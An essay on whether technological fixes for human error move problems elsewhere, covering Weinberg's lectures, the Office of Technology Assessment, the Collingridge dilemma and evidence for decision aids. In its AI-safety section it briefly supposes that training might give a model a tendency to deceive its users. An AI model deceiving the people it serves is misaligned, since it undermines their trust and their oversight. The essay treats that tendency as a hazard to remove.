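# The technofix critique: do technological solutions to human error move the problem elsewhere?

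## What a technological fix is and what its critics claim

A technological fix, or technofix, is an attempt to solve a social or human problem by engineering, with little or no change in people's behaviour or institutions. For example, a factory might fit a machine with a guard that keeps workers' hands away from the blade instead of training workers to keep their hands clear. Sociologists, philosophers and historians have raised several objections to such fixes since the 1960s. The most enduring is that a fix often moves a problem elsewhere without solving it. The dispute now applies to tools that correct human judgement, such as a formula that estimates a patient's risk or a language model that drafts an official's decision.

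Engineers proposed technological fixes long before the term existed. In February 1921 Howard Scott, spokesman for a group of engineers and social thinkers in New York, gave a newspaper interview about streetcars. Passengers riding on crowded running boards were falling off and hurting themselves, and laws, policing and public education had all failed to stop it. "The engineers solved it easily," Scott said. "They built cars that didn't have platforms." Once the cars had retracting steps and closing doors, nobody needed a rule about running boards. Johnston (2018), in *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All*, recounts how Scott's later organisation, Technocracy Inc., repeated the story on postcards and placards for eight decades. The story is a parable and gives no injury counts from before or after the change, but it is appealing because removing the platforms also removed the chance of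 falling off them.

### Weinberg's lectures

The term "technological fix" came from Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory and had helped to design the first nuclear reactors. In his lecture *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) reasoned that a social problem exists because many people individually behave in ways that society finds unacceptable. Solving it through law, education or moral appeal, which he called social engineering, therefore requires changing many people's minds. A technological project needs far fewer decisions. Once Roosevelt had chosen to pursue atomic energy, mobilising the Manhattan Project was simple by comparison.

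Six weeks later, in Chicago, Weinberg (1966) gave a fuller definition in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*. A "Quick Technological Fix" is within the grasp of modern technology, and it either eliminates the original social problem without requiring individuals to change their social attitudes, or alters the problem enough to make a solution more feasible. The clause about attitudes was new in the June version. Under the second half of the definition, a device can count as a fix even if it only makes the problem easier for someone else to solve.

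One of Weinberg's examples was the intrauterine device (IUD), which depends mainly on a woman's consent once, whereas the contraceptive pill depends on her motivation every day. He reported that India's government was contributing five million IUDs a year and hoped to reduce annual births from 20 million to 13 million. In June he added safer cars, crediting the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader with the idea that a better car would cut deaths sooner, and probably more surely, than a campaign for careful driving. Whether drivers then take more risks is an empirical question. Later accounts often list cigarette filters too, but the filters aren't in either lecture. Johnston (2018), in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*, traces the example to a letter of July 1967.

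Weinberg proposed giving free air conditioners to Black families in Watts, a Los Angeles neighbourhood where a week of rioting broke out in August 1965 after police treated a Black motorist harshly. In his lectures he called this a "really fanciful" fix, based on the theory that riots follow hot weather. He was more earnest in the letters Johnston found in the archives. Two days after the riots ended, he was urging the idea on President Johnson's assistant for science and technology. Four days later, he sent the head of California's riot inquiry an estimate of $40 million for about 150,000 dwellings. He admitted to a colleague that the approach was "superficial and possibly heartless", but thought it might work anyway.

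Weinberg acknowledged to both audiences that technological fixes tend "to replace one social problem with another". He called his most ambitious example, peace through fear of the hydrogen bomb, "metastable", meaning that it would last only until a large enough disturbance upset it. He also agreed with the social engineers that technology would never replace their work. He defended fixes on practical grounds. They work with people as they are, so they can succeed where persuasion has failed, and they give slower reforms time to take effect. Newberry's encyclopedia entry, *Technological Fix*, lists another advocate, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who argued in 1968 for using technology to treat the symptoms of pressing social problems.

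### The objections

The most direct criticism came nearly a decade later from the sociologists Burns and Studer (1975), in *Reflections on Alvin M. Weinberg*. They accepted safer cars and the polio vaccine, which fit values that people already hold, but objected to Weinberg's treatment of poverty. He had argued that mass production made poverty a tractable problem by producing enough goods for everyone. Burns and Studer pointed to relative deprivation and rising expectations: people judge what they have against what others have and what they have come to expect, so higher output can leave them as dissatisfied as before. They also thought that his approach confined him to "second-order" problems, those caused by earlier technological fixes.

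In a further reply in 1976 they called his solutions "scientistic" and "reductionistic". Scientism here means an unwarranted faith that the methods of physical science can settle social questions, and reductionism means narrowing a complicated problem to the part those methods can handle. Weinberg answered that social fixes also have unforeseen side effects, and have gone wrong more often, because they address the underlying problem. In a commencement address he cited Karl Marx's programme and the strains on the US Constitution under Nixon as examples. He fairly asks critics to examine their own remedies as hard as his, but two examples do not establish which kind of fix fails more often.

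Richard Meier, a chemist turned planner whose work Weinberg admired, was a friendlier critic and made a narrower point. He looked at Weinberg's proposal for huge nuclear complexes that would desalt seawater and supply farms and factories. Meier wrote that earlier schemes of that type had been "dismal failures" because their planners had neglected settlement procedures, laws, customs, education and marketing. On this view, a fix works only if planners also do the social engineering it was meant to avoid.

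The Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess asked in 1973 whose interests technological fixes serve. As Johnston summarises him, enthusiasm for such fixes favours the status quo because it rests on unexamined assumptions about what is "reasonable" and so frames the problem narrowly. Weinberg's discussion of water supports Naess's argument. Green lawns and swimming pools were "part of the good life, American style, 1966", and the technologist, as Weinberg presented him, asked what right anyone had to deny people these things if engineers could find more water. The technologist took demand for water as given and considered changing only the supply.

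Alan Drengson, another philosopher, added in the 1980s that fixes are too often short-term and incomplete, and so can hide the deeper sources of a problem. Weinberg and his critics agree that a fix may relieve symptoms, but disagree about what happens next. Weinberg expected reformers to use the relief, while Drengson's worry implies that relief can remove the reason to reform. Neither can be right in every case, because the outcome depends on whether anyone keeps working on the cause once the symptom has eased. In Watts, for example, the effect of air conditioning would have depended on whether police reform was also under way.

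A more recent name for the fault is solutionism, the habit of treating complex matters as well-defined problems that have a technical solution. The writer Evgeny Morozov popularized the word in *To Save Everything, Click Here*, his critique of Silicon Valley. The charge of solutionism concerns an earlier step than Drengson's complaint does, because the mistake lies in how someone came to see a problem in the first place. Weinberg had noticed that solutions can shape which problems people see, and this did not trouble him. He observed that a "crisp and beautiful technological solution" often helps people to focus on the problem that it solves, and he doubted that anyone would have worried so much about a future energy shortage if nuclear power had not been available to end it.

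### What "displacement" can mean

Displacement occurs when a fix removes a problem where people first saw it, but the problem reappears in another form, in another place, at another time or for another person. The word covers four distinct claims, and one may be true of a given fix when the others are not.

Errors may change form. A spelling checker catches misspelled words but misses wrong words that are spelled correctly, so the misspellings disappear while the wrong words remain, or become more common if the writer stops rereading.

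Errors and harms may also move to other people or to a later time. Weinberg himself complained that every American water shortage had led to an aqueduct that took water from somebody too poor or too weak to prevent it. New York City took water from upstate, and Southern California took it from Northern California. He preferred desalination because taking water from the sea deprives no one of a share. This kind of displacement therefore depends on the design, and a better design can sometimes avoid it. Nuclear waste is an example of a harm that comes later, and according to Johnston, Weinberg came to regret how little Oak Ridge had done to focus attention on it. The US Congress created its Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 partly to foresee such effects.

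A technological fix can also involve redefining the problem. In Weinberg's letters about Watts, anger over policing, racism and poverty gave way to "personal discomfort", which an air conditioner can relieve. Strictly speaking, nothing has moved in such a case, because the original problem remains and a different one has improved.

Responsibility can also shift, either toward the makers of a technology or toward its users. In the early 1960s, the car industry blamed crashes on reckless drivers and bad roads (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026, *Unsafe at any AUC*). Nader's campaign for safer cars put part of the responsibility on manufacturers, who could do something about the crashes. Critics of newer tools are usually concerned with the opposite shift, from the maker of a system to the person who operates it.

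A count of errors can show whether they have changed form or moved to other people, if it runs long enough and includes everyone affected. But it will not show that a tool measures the wrong thing, or that a nurse is now held responsible for a decision she had little control over.

Critics also differ over how much of a problem a fix moves elsewhere. The strong thesis is that a fix only moves the problem, so the total harm stays the same or grows. The historian Thomas Hughes came close to this when he wrote that "most technological fixes leave us in a fix". The weak thesis is that a fix causes harms its promoters leave out. In *The Future for Fixing*, Johnston (2020) describes a typical fix as one whose advocates name the beneficiaries and neglect the harms to others. One of his examples is "smart cities", where a network of sensors that eases traffic for drivers could also help a city government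 identify and contain protesters.

The strong thesis is false as a claim about every fix, though it may be true of a particular tool. The polio vaccine did not move polio elsewhere, and Burns and Studer did not mean to argue otherwise. The weak thesis is very often true, and Weinberg accepted it, but it does not settle whether anyone should use a tool, because a tool can create new errors and still leave fewer errors in total. A vivid example of a side effect is therefore not enough to show that the strong thesis holds for a tool, which requires counting both the errors it creates and the errors it prevents.

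### From streetcars to decision aids

Most of Weinberg's fixes dealt with people who were unwilling to do something, such as use less water or stay sober at the wheel. Human error, by contrast, is a judgement or action that fails to achieve what the person intended, or that the available information should have ruled out, as when a conscientious doctor misreads a scan. People disagree about what counts as human error. Kroll and colleagues warn that accident investigators who stop at the operator's mistake tend to miss the conditions that made the mistake likely.

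A decision aid is any tool, from a checklist formula to a language model, that advises a person who makes the decision. Scott's new streetcar removed the dangerous option, but a decision aid leaves that option open to a person who can ignore good advice, follow bad advice, or be blamed afterwards. By Weinberg's definition, a pure fix requires no change in the people concerned, yet an aid works only if its users respond to it well. Some behaviour therefore still has to change, and all four kinds of displacement can occur.

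### The critique in AI safety

*Unsafe at any AUC*, published in July 2026, applies the argument to artificial intelligence. Its authors work at the Naval Postgraduate School, Google Research and two American universities. The title adapts that of Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*. AUC stands for "area under the curve", a common score for how well a model tells one class of cases from another. Both sides of the technofix dispute have found support in Nader. Weinberg was delighted to hear him say on television that he was "interested in remedies, not causes", and wrote him what amounted to a fan letter. Kroll and colleagues value him for showing that road deaths had no single cause or solution.

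Their case rests on systems safety, an engineering discipline that studies accidents as products of whole systems, including managers, budgets and regulators as well as machines. This tradition treats safety as an emergent property, meaning that it depends on how the parts interact and cannot be judged by examining each part alone. An accident can happen even when every component performs to specification. One of their examples is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing argued to regulators that a new flight subsystem had already performed successfully in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in key ways that Boeing did not communicate to pilots, and fatal accidents followed. The critics also blame business pressure, which led the company to suppress safety work.

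On this account, a model's benchmark score describes only one component of a larger system, and "reliability is not safety", as the authors put it. A better score may even mean more harm. For example, a classifier that makes fewer mistakes can make automated surveillance more effective, and so more harmful to the people under surveillance.

They then accuse AI safety research itself of solutionism. Much of that research, they say, tries to make models more reliable or to raise the standards that models must meet, for instance through alignment, which is training a model to behave as its developers intend. Other work consists of audits and documentation whose effect on safety nobody has validated. In their view, which closely fits Burns and Studer's remark about second-order problems, all of this research responds to a technology's problems with more or better technology, and assumes that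 someone can solve problems that in fact need continual management and repair. They also object that monitoring models after release and giving users explanations to interpret leave operators to notice and control the risks. When a medical chatbot recommends drugs that a patient should not take, the blame falls on the nurse who failed to catch the error.

A defender of technical safety work could base much of a reply on the paper's own concessions. The paper calls properties such as robustness and good benchmark performance "necessary" for responsible design, and says that it does not dismiss technical improvements. It also endorses redesign that eliminates a hazard altogether, as in Scott's streetcar example, as the gold standard of safety intervention. If training has given a model a tendency to deceive its users, then removing that tendency is a redesign of this kind, and a reporting line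 or safety officer is no substitute for it. The paper rejects talk of risk "from AI" as such, and its reply would be that a model becomes dangerous or harmless only in some setting. The disagreement is partly about where the hazard lies, and the answer may differ from one hazard to another.

The defender could also repeat Weinberg's old reply about social fixes. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that a company cannot simply install a safety culture, that appointing an official dissenter has limited effect when the dissent is not authentic, and that it remains an open question whether their favoured method of hazard analysis carries over to AI. Their best evidence from computing is how large internet platforms stay reliable. Managers agree in advance on a tolerable amount of failure and postpone new features once a service has used it up. This is a good example of organisation achieving what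 better components alone had not. As Kroll and colleagues point out, though, it also depends on leaders who see a business interest in reliability, and many harms from AI fall on people who are not the company's customers.

The hardest point to settle is which standard of safety to use. Kroll and colleagues consider a system that causes harm unsafe, however well it performs. They distinguish safety in this sense from risk management, in which harm below some threshold is acceptable. Their standard suits an engineer who is looking for hazards to design out. It is less help to a hospital that must choose between a fallible tool and fallible doctors working without it, because both options fail the test and the hospital still has to find out which harms fewer patients.

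## How technology assessment tried to foresee side effects

Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's intended and unintended effects. It tries to identify those effects in advance, so that a hospital choosing between a fallible tool and fallible doctors, for example, can learn the tool's side effects before buying it. Weinberg had conceded that technological fixes tend to create new problems. While he was lecturing, members of the US Congress were working out who could warn them of such problems early enough to act.

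### From hearings to an act of Congress

Emilio Daddario, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the House subcommittee that opened hearings on scientific advice in October 1963. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, finds two motives behind what followed. Members felt outmatched by the executive branch, which had its own scientists. Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees got their expert advice from the same people who had conceived a programme and would spend its money.

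The other motive was Daddario's own concern about the damage technology was doing to the environment. From 1966 he promoted an "early warning" body through which outside experts would monitor new technologies and alert Congress to harmful ones. When he introduced his bill in April 1970, he argued that almost every major ill could be traced to some application of technology, but that managing technology better was at least part of the cure for each.

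Larry Ruff, an economist at the University of California at San Diego, raised the most searching objection. He told the subcommittee that human societies were too complex for any committee to determine the effects of a technology, "even in the past". He said Congress should instead charge each polluter a fee. A fee requires no prediction, because whoever causes the harm pays as it appears. But someone must see the harm and trace it to a source, which is easier with chimney smoke than with a diagnosis that a doctor missed because a computer failed to prompt her.

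Critics in industry called the proposal "technology arrestment". Daddario answered that he wanted information and had no plan to regulate every gadget. By the time the House debated the bill in February 1972, its supporters were presenting the new office mainly as a counterweight to the executive branch. Jack Brooks of Texas won an amendment that took the president's appointees off the office's governing board. The House then passed the bill 256 to 118, and President Nixon signed it that October.

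### How the office worked, and why it closed

The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 directed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to provide "early indications" of a technology's probable benefits and harms. *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a history the Congressional Research Service wrote for Congress in 2020, describes the office's rules. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, governed the office together with the director, who sat on the board without a vote. The board could start a study, and so could the director in consultation with the board. The chair of a congressional committee could also start one, either independently or at the request of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. Ordinary members of Congress and citizens had no right to start a study.

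Congress also created an advisory council of ten public members and the heads of two other congressional agencies. Some members hoped to suggest topics, but Kunkle shows that OTA's board quickly excluded them. The board approved the first study, on generic drugs, without waiting a month for the council to meet, and one senator called the idea of waiting "ridiculous". The council's chairman resigned in 1975. OTA's second director drew up his own list of priorities and stayed barely a year. His successor, the physicist John Gibbons, restored the office's standing by surveying committees about what they needed. By then OTA had changed from an early-warning body into a service that answered committees' questions, so it was poorly placed to warn of dangers no committee had asked about.

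Staff at the Office of Technology Assessment recruited a separate advisory panel for each study. The panel for *Safe Skies for Tomorrow* (1988), on airline safety, included a Boeing engineer, a United Airlines executive, a safety official of the pilots' union and the president of Public Citizen, the consumer group that Ralph Nader founded. Panel members gave advice but did not have to endorse the result. Reports set out options for Congress without recommending one. Over more than two decades, the office produced about 750 documents, including background papers and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments.

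In 1995 a new Republican majority set out to shrink the government and stopped OTA's funding, which had reached $21.3 million a year. The Congressional Research Service reports that Ron Packard, who managed the bill in the House, praised OTA's staff but saw "serious duplication" with the General Accounting Office (GAO) and the Research Service itself, while Senator Daniel Inouye replied that GAO employed auditors and accountants, not scientists. The duplication charge looks weak, because the agencies did different work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Technology Assessment and Congress* explains that GAO mainly evaluated programmes already running and the Research Service answered queries quickly, while OTA studied technical matters in more depth.

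The complaint about delay was stronger. A full study could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said too many arrived well after the decision. Conservatives also accused OTA of bias, especially over a 1984 paper critical of President Reagan's planned missile defence. Gibbons chose three reviewers, who advised him not to withdraw the paper, but the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, considered them hostile to missile defence. OTA largely avoided contentious subjects afterwards. In Kunkle's view, this caution made it more vulnerable, because it became easier to argue that another agency could do the same work.

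### A study of hospital computers

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Policy Implications of Medical Information Systems* (1977) is a useful test of what the method could foresee, because it assessed computer systems for advising doctors while few hospitals had them. The Senate Committee on Human Resources, worried about the quality and rising cost of care, asked what such systems could and could not do, what influenced their adoption, and what the federal government might do about them.

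The staff first narrowed the subject to systems that stored patients' records, served a whole institution and supplied information during treatment. They recruited a panel of twelve from hospitals, universities, professional bodies and local government. One member, Octo Barnett, directed the laboratory that had built one of the systems under study, so he had both first-hand knowledge and a stake in the findings.

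Existing systems differed so much in their goals, effects and costs that none was representative, so the staff described three to show the range. At El Camino Hospital in California, doctors ordered drugs and tests by pointing a light-pen at lists on a screen. At the Harvard Community Health Plan in Boston, clerks typed in data from coded forms, and for a few conditions Barnett's system, COSTAR, printed a reminder when a patient's care departed from agreed standards. The University of Vermont's system, PROMIS, went furthest, leading doctors through a series of screens in which each answer determined the next, and requiring a reason for every action.

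The evidence was encouraging but limited. After El Camino installed its system, total errors in giving medicines fell by about half. That total includes any new errors of this kind that the system caused, but a before-and-after comparison at one hospital cannot rule out other causes for the drop. In an Indiana diabetes clinic, doctors responded to 36 percent of certain medication-related events when a computer reminded them and to 11 percent when it did not. A larger study in the same outpatient department, with 390 reminder rules, found that doctors who received recommendations responded to twice as many events as a control group did.

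OTA finished with eight options. The first was to leave matters to the market. Others included paying for evaluations, subsidising approved systems, appointing a central body to check the medical content, and setting standards for confidentiality.

Several of OTA's warnings were good. It saw that anyone who broke into computer files could compile lists of people with a given illness or social history, which is difficult with paper records. It saw that unproven treatments might enter the systems as guidelines for doctors, and suggested that the National Library of Medicine could vet the content. It noted that a doctor who departed from a built-in guideline might have to justify the decision in court. It expected manufacturers to concentrate on billing and efficiency and to neglect functions that mainly helped patients, because administrators did the buying.

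The staff also reported a measured case of displaced work in El Camino's surgical units, where time spent on clerical tasks fell by 47 percent but nurses also spent less time caring for patients directly.

OTA did not discuss over-reliance or whether doctors might receive too many reminders to heed. It treated a reduced need for memory purely as a benefit, and suggested that medical schools could spend less time on facts and more on decision-making. It did not ask how doctors trained that way would cope when the computer gave no advice or wrong advice. It also did not ask whether choosing from screen menus might cause new errors, as computerised prescribing later did.

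Yet the Indiana results contained clues to some of this. When reminded, doctors responded to 36 percent of events and did not respond to the other 64 percent. They may have had good reasons, or they may already have stopped paying attention to the reminders. In the larger study, doctors responded less often once they left the group that received recommendations. The researchers concluded, plausibly, that the earlier lapses had come from busy clinics and not from ignorance. But the drop also meant that the improvement depended on continued reminders, and a reader might have wondered whether doctors would come to treat the absence of a reminder as a sign that nothing was wrong.

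### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in Birmingham, published *The Social Control of Technology*, which described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easy to change early on, but nobody can predict its effects well at that stage. Wide use reveals the effects, but by then investments, habits and other systems depend on the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive. Ruff had described the first half of this dilemma to Daddario a decade earlier.

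For decision aids, the first half is only partly true, because some effects can be predicted from the design alone. For example, if many hospitals draw on one library of medical advice, a mistake in the library will reach them all. OTA discussed such a central library in 1977, but only as a way to keep the advice uniformly good.

Other effects had already appeared in aviation, where by the late 1970s researchers were asking how automatic cockpit devices affected pilots' performance. OTA could have asked the same question about doctors. Its failure to do so seems to have come more from studying only hospitals than from any limit on what people could know in 1977.

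Early use of a technology reveals further effects if someone collects the evidence. Orlady (1991) describes one such effort in *Advanced Cockpit Technology In the Real World*. Staff of NASA and its confidential reporting system selected incident reports from crews of newer airliners, such as the Boeing 757 and 767, and telephoned the pilots with prepared questions about the automation. This approach finds problems that pilots notice and report, but it is less likely to find a slow loss of skill, which a pilot may not notice until the automation fails.

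The hardest effects to foresee are those that depend on how institutions respond. OTA could not tell whether hospital computers would lead to more malpractice suits or fewer, because the computers might prevent some errors but leave a clearer record of the rest, and no hospital had data on lawsuits before and after their introduction. The size of an effect is also harder to predict than its existence. In 1977 a careful analyst could have predicted that some doctors would follow bad advice from a computer, but nobody could have said how many, or therefore whether the tool would add more errors than it removed.

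The second half of the dilemma holds up better, although the changes an organization makes around a technology are often harder to reverse than the technology itself. A hospital can switch off a badly chosen reminder in an afternoon. But after El Camino's system arrived, the hospital reassigned nurses and in many cases cut their numbers, and it could not have reversed those changes as quickly.

Laws can also settle a decision before anyone has studied it. Congress required most airliners to carry collision-avoidance equipment by December 1991. Only after that, a Senate subcommittee asked the Office of Technology Assessment whether the timetable was a safety risk. Congress later gave airlines until the end of 1993. The assessment came too late to inform the decision to require the equipment, but the schedule could still change.

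### Assessing a technology during its design

Collingridge recommended that developers rely less on prediction, proceed in small steps, keep designs flexible and make mistakes easy to correct. Flexible designs cost more at first, but OTA cited a projection that they would pay for themselves once ten or more institutions used the same system, because adapting a rigid system to each one would cost more. The projection included the cost of modifying software but not of retraining staff who had come to depend on it. Their working practices may be hard to reverse even if changes to the software can be reversed.

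Dutch researchers developed a second reply, constructive technology assessment, in the 1980s. Designers, users and other affected people examine a technology together while it is taking shape, and their findings go straight into the design, instead of an outside assessor reporting to a legislature. The early hospital systems offer a rough comparison. El Camino's doctors worked with programmers on the content of the screens, and 78 percent of the doctors used the resulting system. Doctors were expected to adapt to PROMIS, and the attending physicians on its one ward voted eight to six to stop using it.

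However, a tool's popularity with users is a poor guide to some of its side effects. A doctor who has come to rely on a tool may find this convenient and not complain to the designers. Users can report that a screen is slow or a reminder irrelevant, but finding out whether they have become less careful requires a test. The doctors who voted against PROMIS may have been defending either good or bad habits, and it is impossible to tell which from the vote alone.

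Participatory assessment brings in people who neither build nor use the technology. From the late 1980s the Danish Board of Technology held consensus conferences, where a small panel of citizens questioned experts for several days and then wrote its own conclusions. OTA consulted organised interests but never developed a way to draw on the informed views of laypeople, according to a Wilson Center study cited by the Congressional Research Service. A former OTA employee called the charge that it lacked citizen participation "outrageous". Both descriptions could be accurate, because organised interests can be represented by union officials and consumer advocates, who are members of the public but not typical ones. Assessments of decision aids often leave out the patient or benefit claimant, who is harmed by an error and may never learn that a computer played a part.

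### From OTA to impact assessments

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) returned to computers in medicine in September 1995, as it was closing. Its report *Bringing Health Care Online* examined innovations including computer-based tools for supporting decisions. In 1977, OTA had listed a subsidy for approved systems as an option, but Congress adopted one only in 2009, when it agreed to pay hospitals and doctors for using certified electronic records. OTA had described a workable policy three decades early, but this had no visible effect on when Congress adopted it.

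GAO, since renamed the Government Accountability Office, took over part of OTA's role. Congress gave it up to $500,000 for a trial assessment in 2002 of ways to identify people at the border by fingerprints and similar traits. According to the Congressional Research Service, GAO completed 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. In 2019 it opened a dedicated science and technology unit and planned to expand its staff of analysts from 49 to 140. Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so it could reopen OTA by funding it. The House included $6 million for this in its version of the 2020 budget, but the final law did not.

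More recent rules give the task to whoever is about to use a system. Since 2019 Canada has required federal departments to complete an algorithmic impact assessment before they automate all or part of an administrative decision. Officials answer a questionnaire about the system, its data and the people affected, and their answers determine which of four impact levels the system falls under. Higher levels have stricter requirements, such as outside review, and at the top two levels a person must make the final decision.

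The European Union's AI Act contains a similar duty, the fundamental-rights impact assessment, which will apply once the Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems take effect. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first using a system, they must describe how they will use it, whom it may affect, what harm it could do, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if things go wrong. They must then notify a regulator but do not need its approval.

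These assessments avoid OTA's worst problem because they are tied to a decision that someone is about to make, but they lack OTA's independence. A department that wants a system scores the system itself, and a lower score means less work. Canada at least attaches consequences to the answers, so a department may redesign a system to reach a lower level, which would be a real effect, or it may just answer generously. The published score cannot be used to tell which happened, because it does not show what the department would have built without the questionnaire. The European duty has no record yet. Kroll and colleagues complain that nobody has validated the effect of such documentation on safety, which applies to both the Canadian and European requirements.

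Either form would probably have prompted El Camino to think about privacy, which OTA had foreseen anyway. Over-reliance is harder to identify with a form, because an official can truthfully write that a doctor reviews every recommendation without knowing how often doctors accept the wrong ones. To find out, the hospital would have to run a trial like those in the Indiana clinics, with some doctors using the tool and others working without it, and include cases where the tool's advice is wrong.

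## The case for correcting human judgement with technology

People working unaided make many errors, and defenders of decision aids argue that using a tool often leaves fewer in total. Their evidence comes from studies that compare people's judgements with the output of a formula or machine, or that test people with and without such a tool. The results have often favoured the tool. The defenders' case is strongest where a later fact, such as a biopsy result, shows who was right.

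### Bias and noise

Bias is error in one direction, while noise is scatter, either between people who judge the same case or in one person who judges it on different days. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein illustrate the difference with teams at a shooting arcade. A biased team's shots land close together but away from the bull's-eye, and a noisy team's shots land all over the target.

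Suppose two people commit the same crime and the right sentence for each is five years. One judge imposes four years and another imposes eight. The average is six, so the court has a bias of one year towards severity. Each sentence is two years from that average, and this spread is the noise. Statisticians often measure total error by squaring each mistake and averaging the squares. Here the mistakes are one year too few and three years too many, so the total error is (1² + 3²) / 2 = 5. This equals the square of the bias plus the square of the noise (1² + 2² = 5), so reducing the noise lowers the total error even if the bias stays the same.

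Suppose a rule sets every such sentence at six years, the judges' own average. The bias remains but the noise disappears, and total error falls from 5 to 1. The defendant who would have received eight years is better off, but the one who would have received four now serves two more, which makes his sentence one year too long instead of one year too short. A rule can therefore greatly reduce total error and still harm someone who would have been lucky without it. The calculation also gives a year too many in prison the same weight as a year too few, which many people would dispute.

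### Formulas against experts

The psychologist Paul Meehl made the classic case for formulas in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He reviewed about 20 studies in which experts and simple formulas had predicted outcomes such as whether a prisoner would break parole. In nearly all of them, the formulas did at least as well as the experts. In a 1996 preface, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that later studies had "tended overwhelmingly" to come out the same way.

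In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) compared two ways of combining information about a person to make a prediction. In the clinical method, someone thinks the information over, perhaps with colleagues. In the mechanical method, an equation or other fixed procedure produces the answer. Of the 136 studies that had compared the two methods by then, mechanical prediction was clearly more accurate in 64 and clinical prediction in 8. The other 64 were close to ties.

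The full meta-analysis, which Grove and four co-authors published in 2000, found that mechanical prediction was on average about 10 percent more accurate than expert prediction. It did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and the experts did substantially better in 6 to 16 percent. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) reviewed 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners and found a similar advantage for mechanical prediction, of about 13 percent in the most rigorous studies.

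These averages are modest, and in many studies the expert did as well as the formula. But equal accuracy may be enough to justify using a formula, because it costs far less than an expert's time. The results also concern only how people combine information. In many of the studies, an expert still supplied some of that information, for instance by interviewing a patient and rating the symptoms.

A formula that copies an expert's judgements can be more accurate than the expert. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg took the judgements of 29 clinicians, who had used personality tests to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones, and fitted a formula to each clinician's answers. The formulas were generally a little more accurate than the clinicians. A clinician may give a test score great weight in the morning and less in the afternoon, when he is tired or has just seen a striking case. The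 formula applies his usual weights every time. It also reproduces his bias, as the six-year rule did in the example of the two judges.

A copy also loses whatever the expert sees in an unusual case. Meehl's example was a formula that predicts, quite reliably, that a certain professor will go to the cinema on a Friday night. Anyone who learns that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. But experts who are allowed to overrule a formula can also mistake ordinary cases for exceptions, and studies of people working with AI have measured how well they choose when to overrule it.

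### The argument of *Noise*

The psychologist Kahneman, the business strategy professor Sibony and the legal scholar Sunstein extended this case in their 2021 book *Noise*. They argued that organisations worry about bias and overlook noise, although each contributes independently to error. Noise is easy to overlook because usually only one person judges each case, so nobody sees that a colleague would have decided differently.

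An organisation can measure noise without knowing the right answers. In a noise audit, several employees judge the same cases separately and someone compares the results. *How noisy is your company?* (2021), in the magazine strategy+business, reports on an audit at an insurance company where executives had expected differences of about 10 percent. The typical difference was 55 percent between two underwriters, who set premiums, and 43 percent between two claims adjusters. A gap of 55 percent means that one underwriter might set a premium of $9,500 where another sets one of about $16,700. *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is 'Noise'* (2021), a newspaper essay, cites an experiment in which the sentences chosen by two random judges differed by 3.5 years, on average, for crimes with an average sentence of seven years.

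The book divides this scatter into three parts. Level noise is the difference between a generally lenient judge and a generally severe one. Stable pattern noise arises when a judge is consistently harsher than colleagues on certain kinds of case. Occasion noise comes from mood, fatigue or the weather. Averaging several independent judgements reduces all three. A fixed rule eliminates them, because it gives the same answer whenever the inputs are the same. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, adds that algorithms can avoid the mental shortcuts behind many human biases, though he accepts that they can also perpetuate discrimination in their data. Supporters of algorithms in bail decisions make much the same argument.

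The main objection is that *Noise* defines noise as unwanted variation and so assumes what it needs to show. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a *Michigan Law Review* article on *Noise* and one other book, questions why a lenient judge's departure from the average should count as a flaw. If nine judges in ten sentence too harshly, the lenient one is closest to right, and a rule that copies the majority removes the only good sentences. Kahneman's answer, in an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, was that judges "should be interchangeable", so that a defendant's years in prison do not depend on which judge happens to be in court that day.

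Both sides are partly right about sentencing, because no later fact reveals the correct sentence. An audit can show that judges disagree, but not who is right. The objection is much weaker in medicine. If two radiologists disagree about whether a scan shows cancer, at least one of them is wrong, and a biopsy can often show which. The book distinguishes predictive judgements, which have a right answer, from evaluative ones, which weigh competing goods. Meehl's evidence covers only predictions, because researchers needed known outcomes to score the two methods.

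The *Michigan Law Review* article also disputes the claim that every algorithm is free of noise. A programmer writes a traditional rule out in full, but a machine-learning system derives its rules from examples, and different examples can produce different rules. A language model may also give different answers to the same question, because most language models choose their words partly at random. A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *Gaurav Sood's review of the book Noise by Kahneman et al*, endorses Sood's view that the book's practical recommendations rest on a selective reading of an often weak literature. This criticism weakens the case for particular remedies more than it weakens the evidence that human judgements are scattered.

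### Ground-proximity warnings

In the early 1970s, crews repeatedly flew mechanically sound airliners into hills or water without realising how low they were. Investigators call this controlled flight into terrain. The engineer Donald Bateman developed a warning device that used a radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing a signal off the ground directly below. The device sounded an alarm when the aircraft was sinking too fast or the ground was rising too quickly beneath it. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. US regulators then gave airlines about a year to fit the device to large aircraft.

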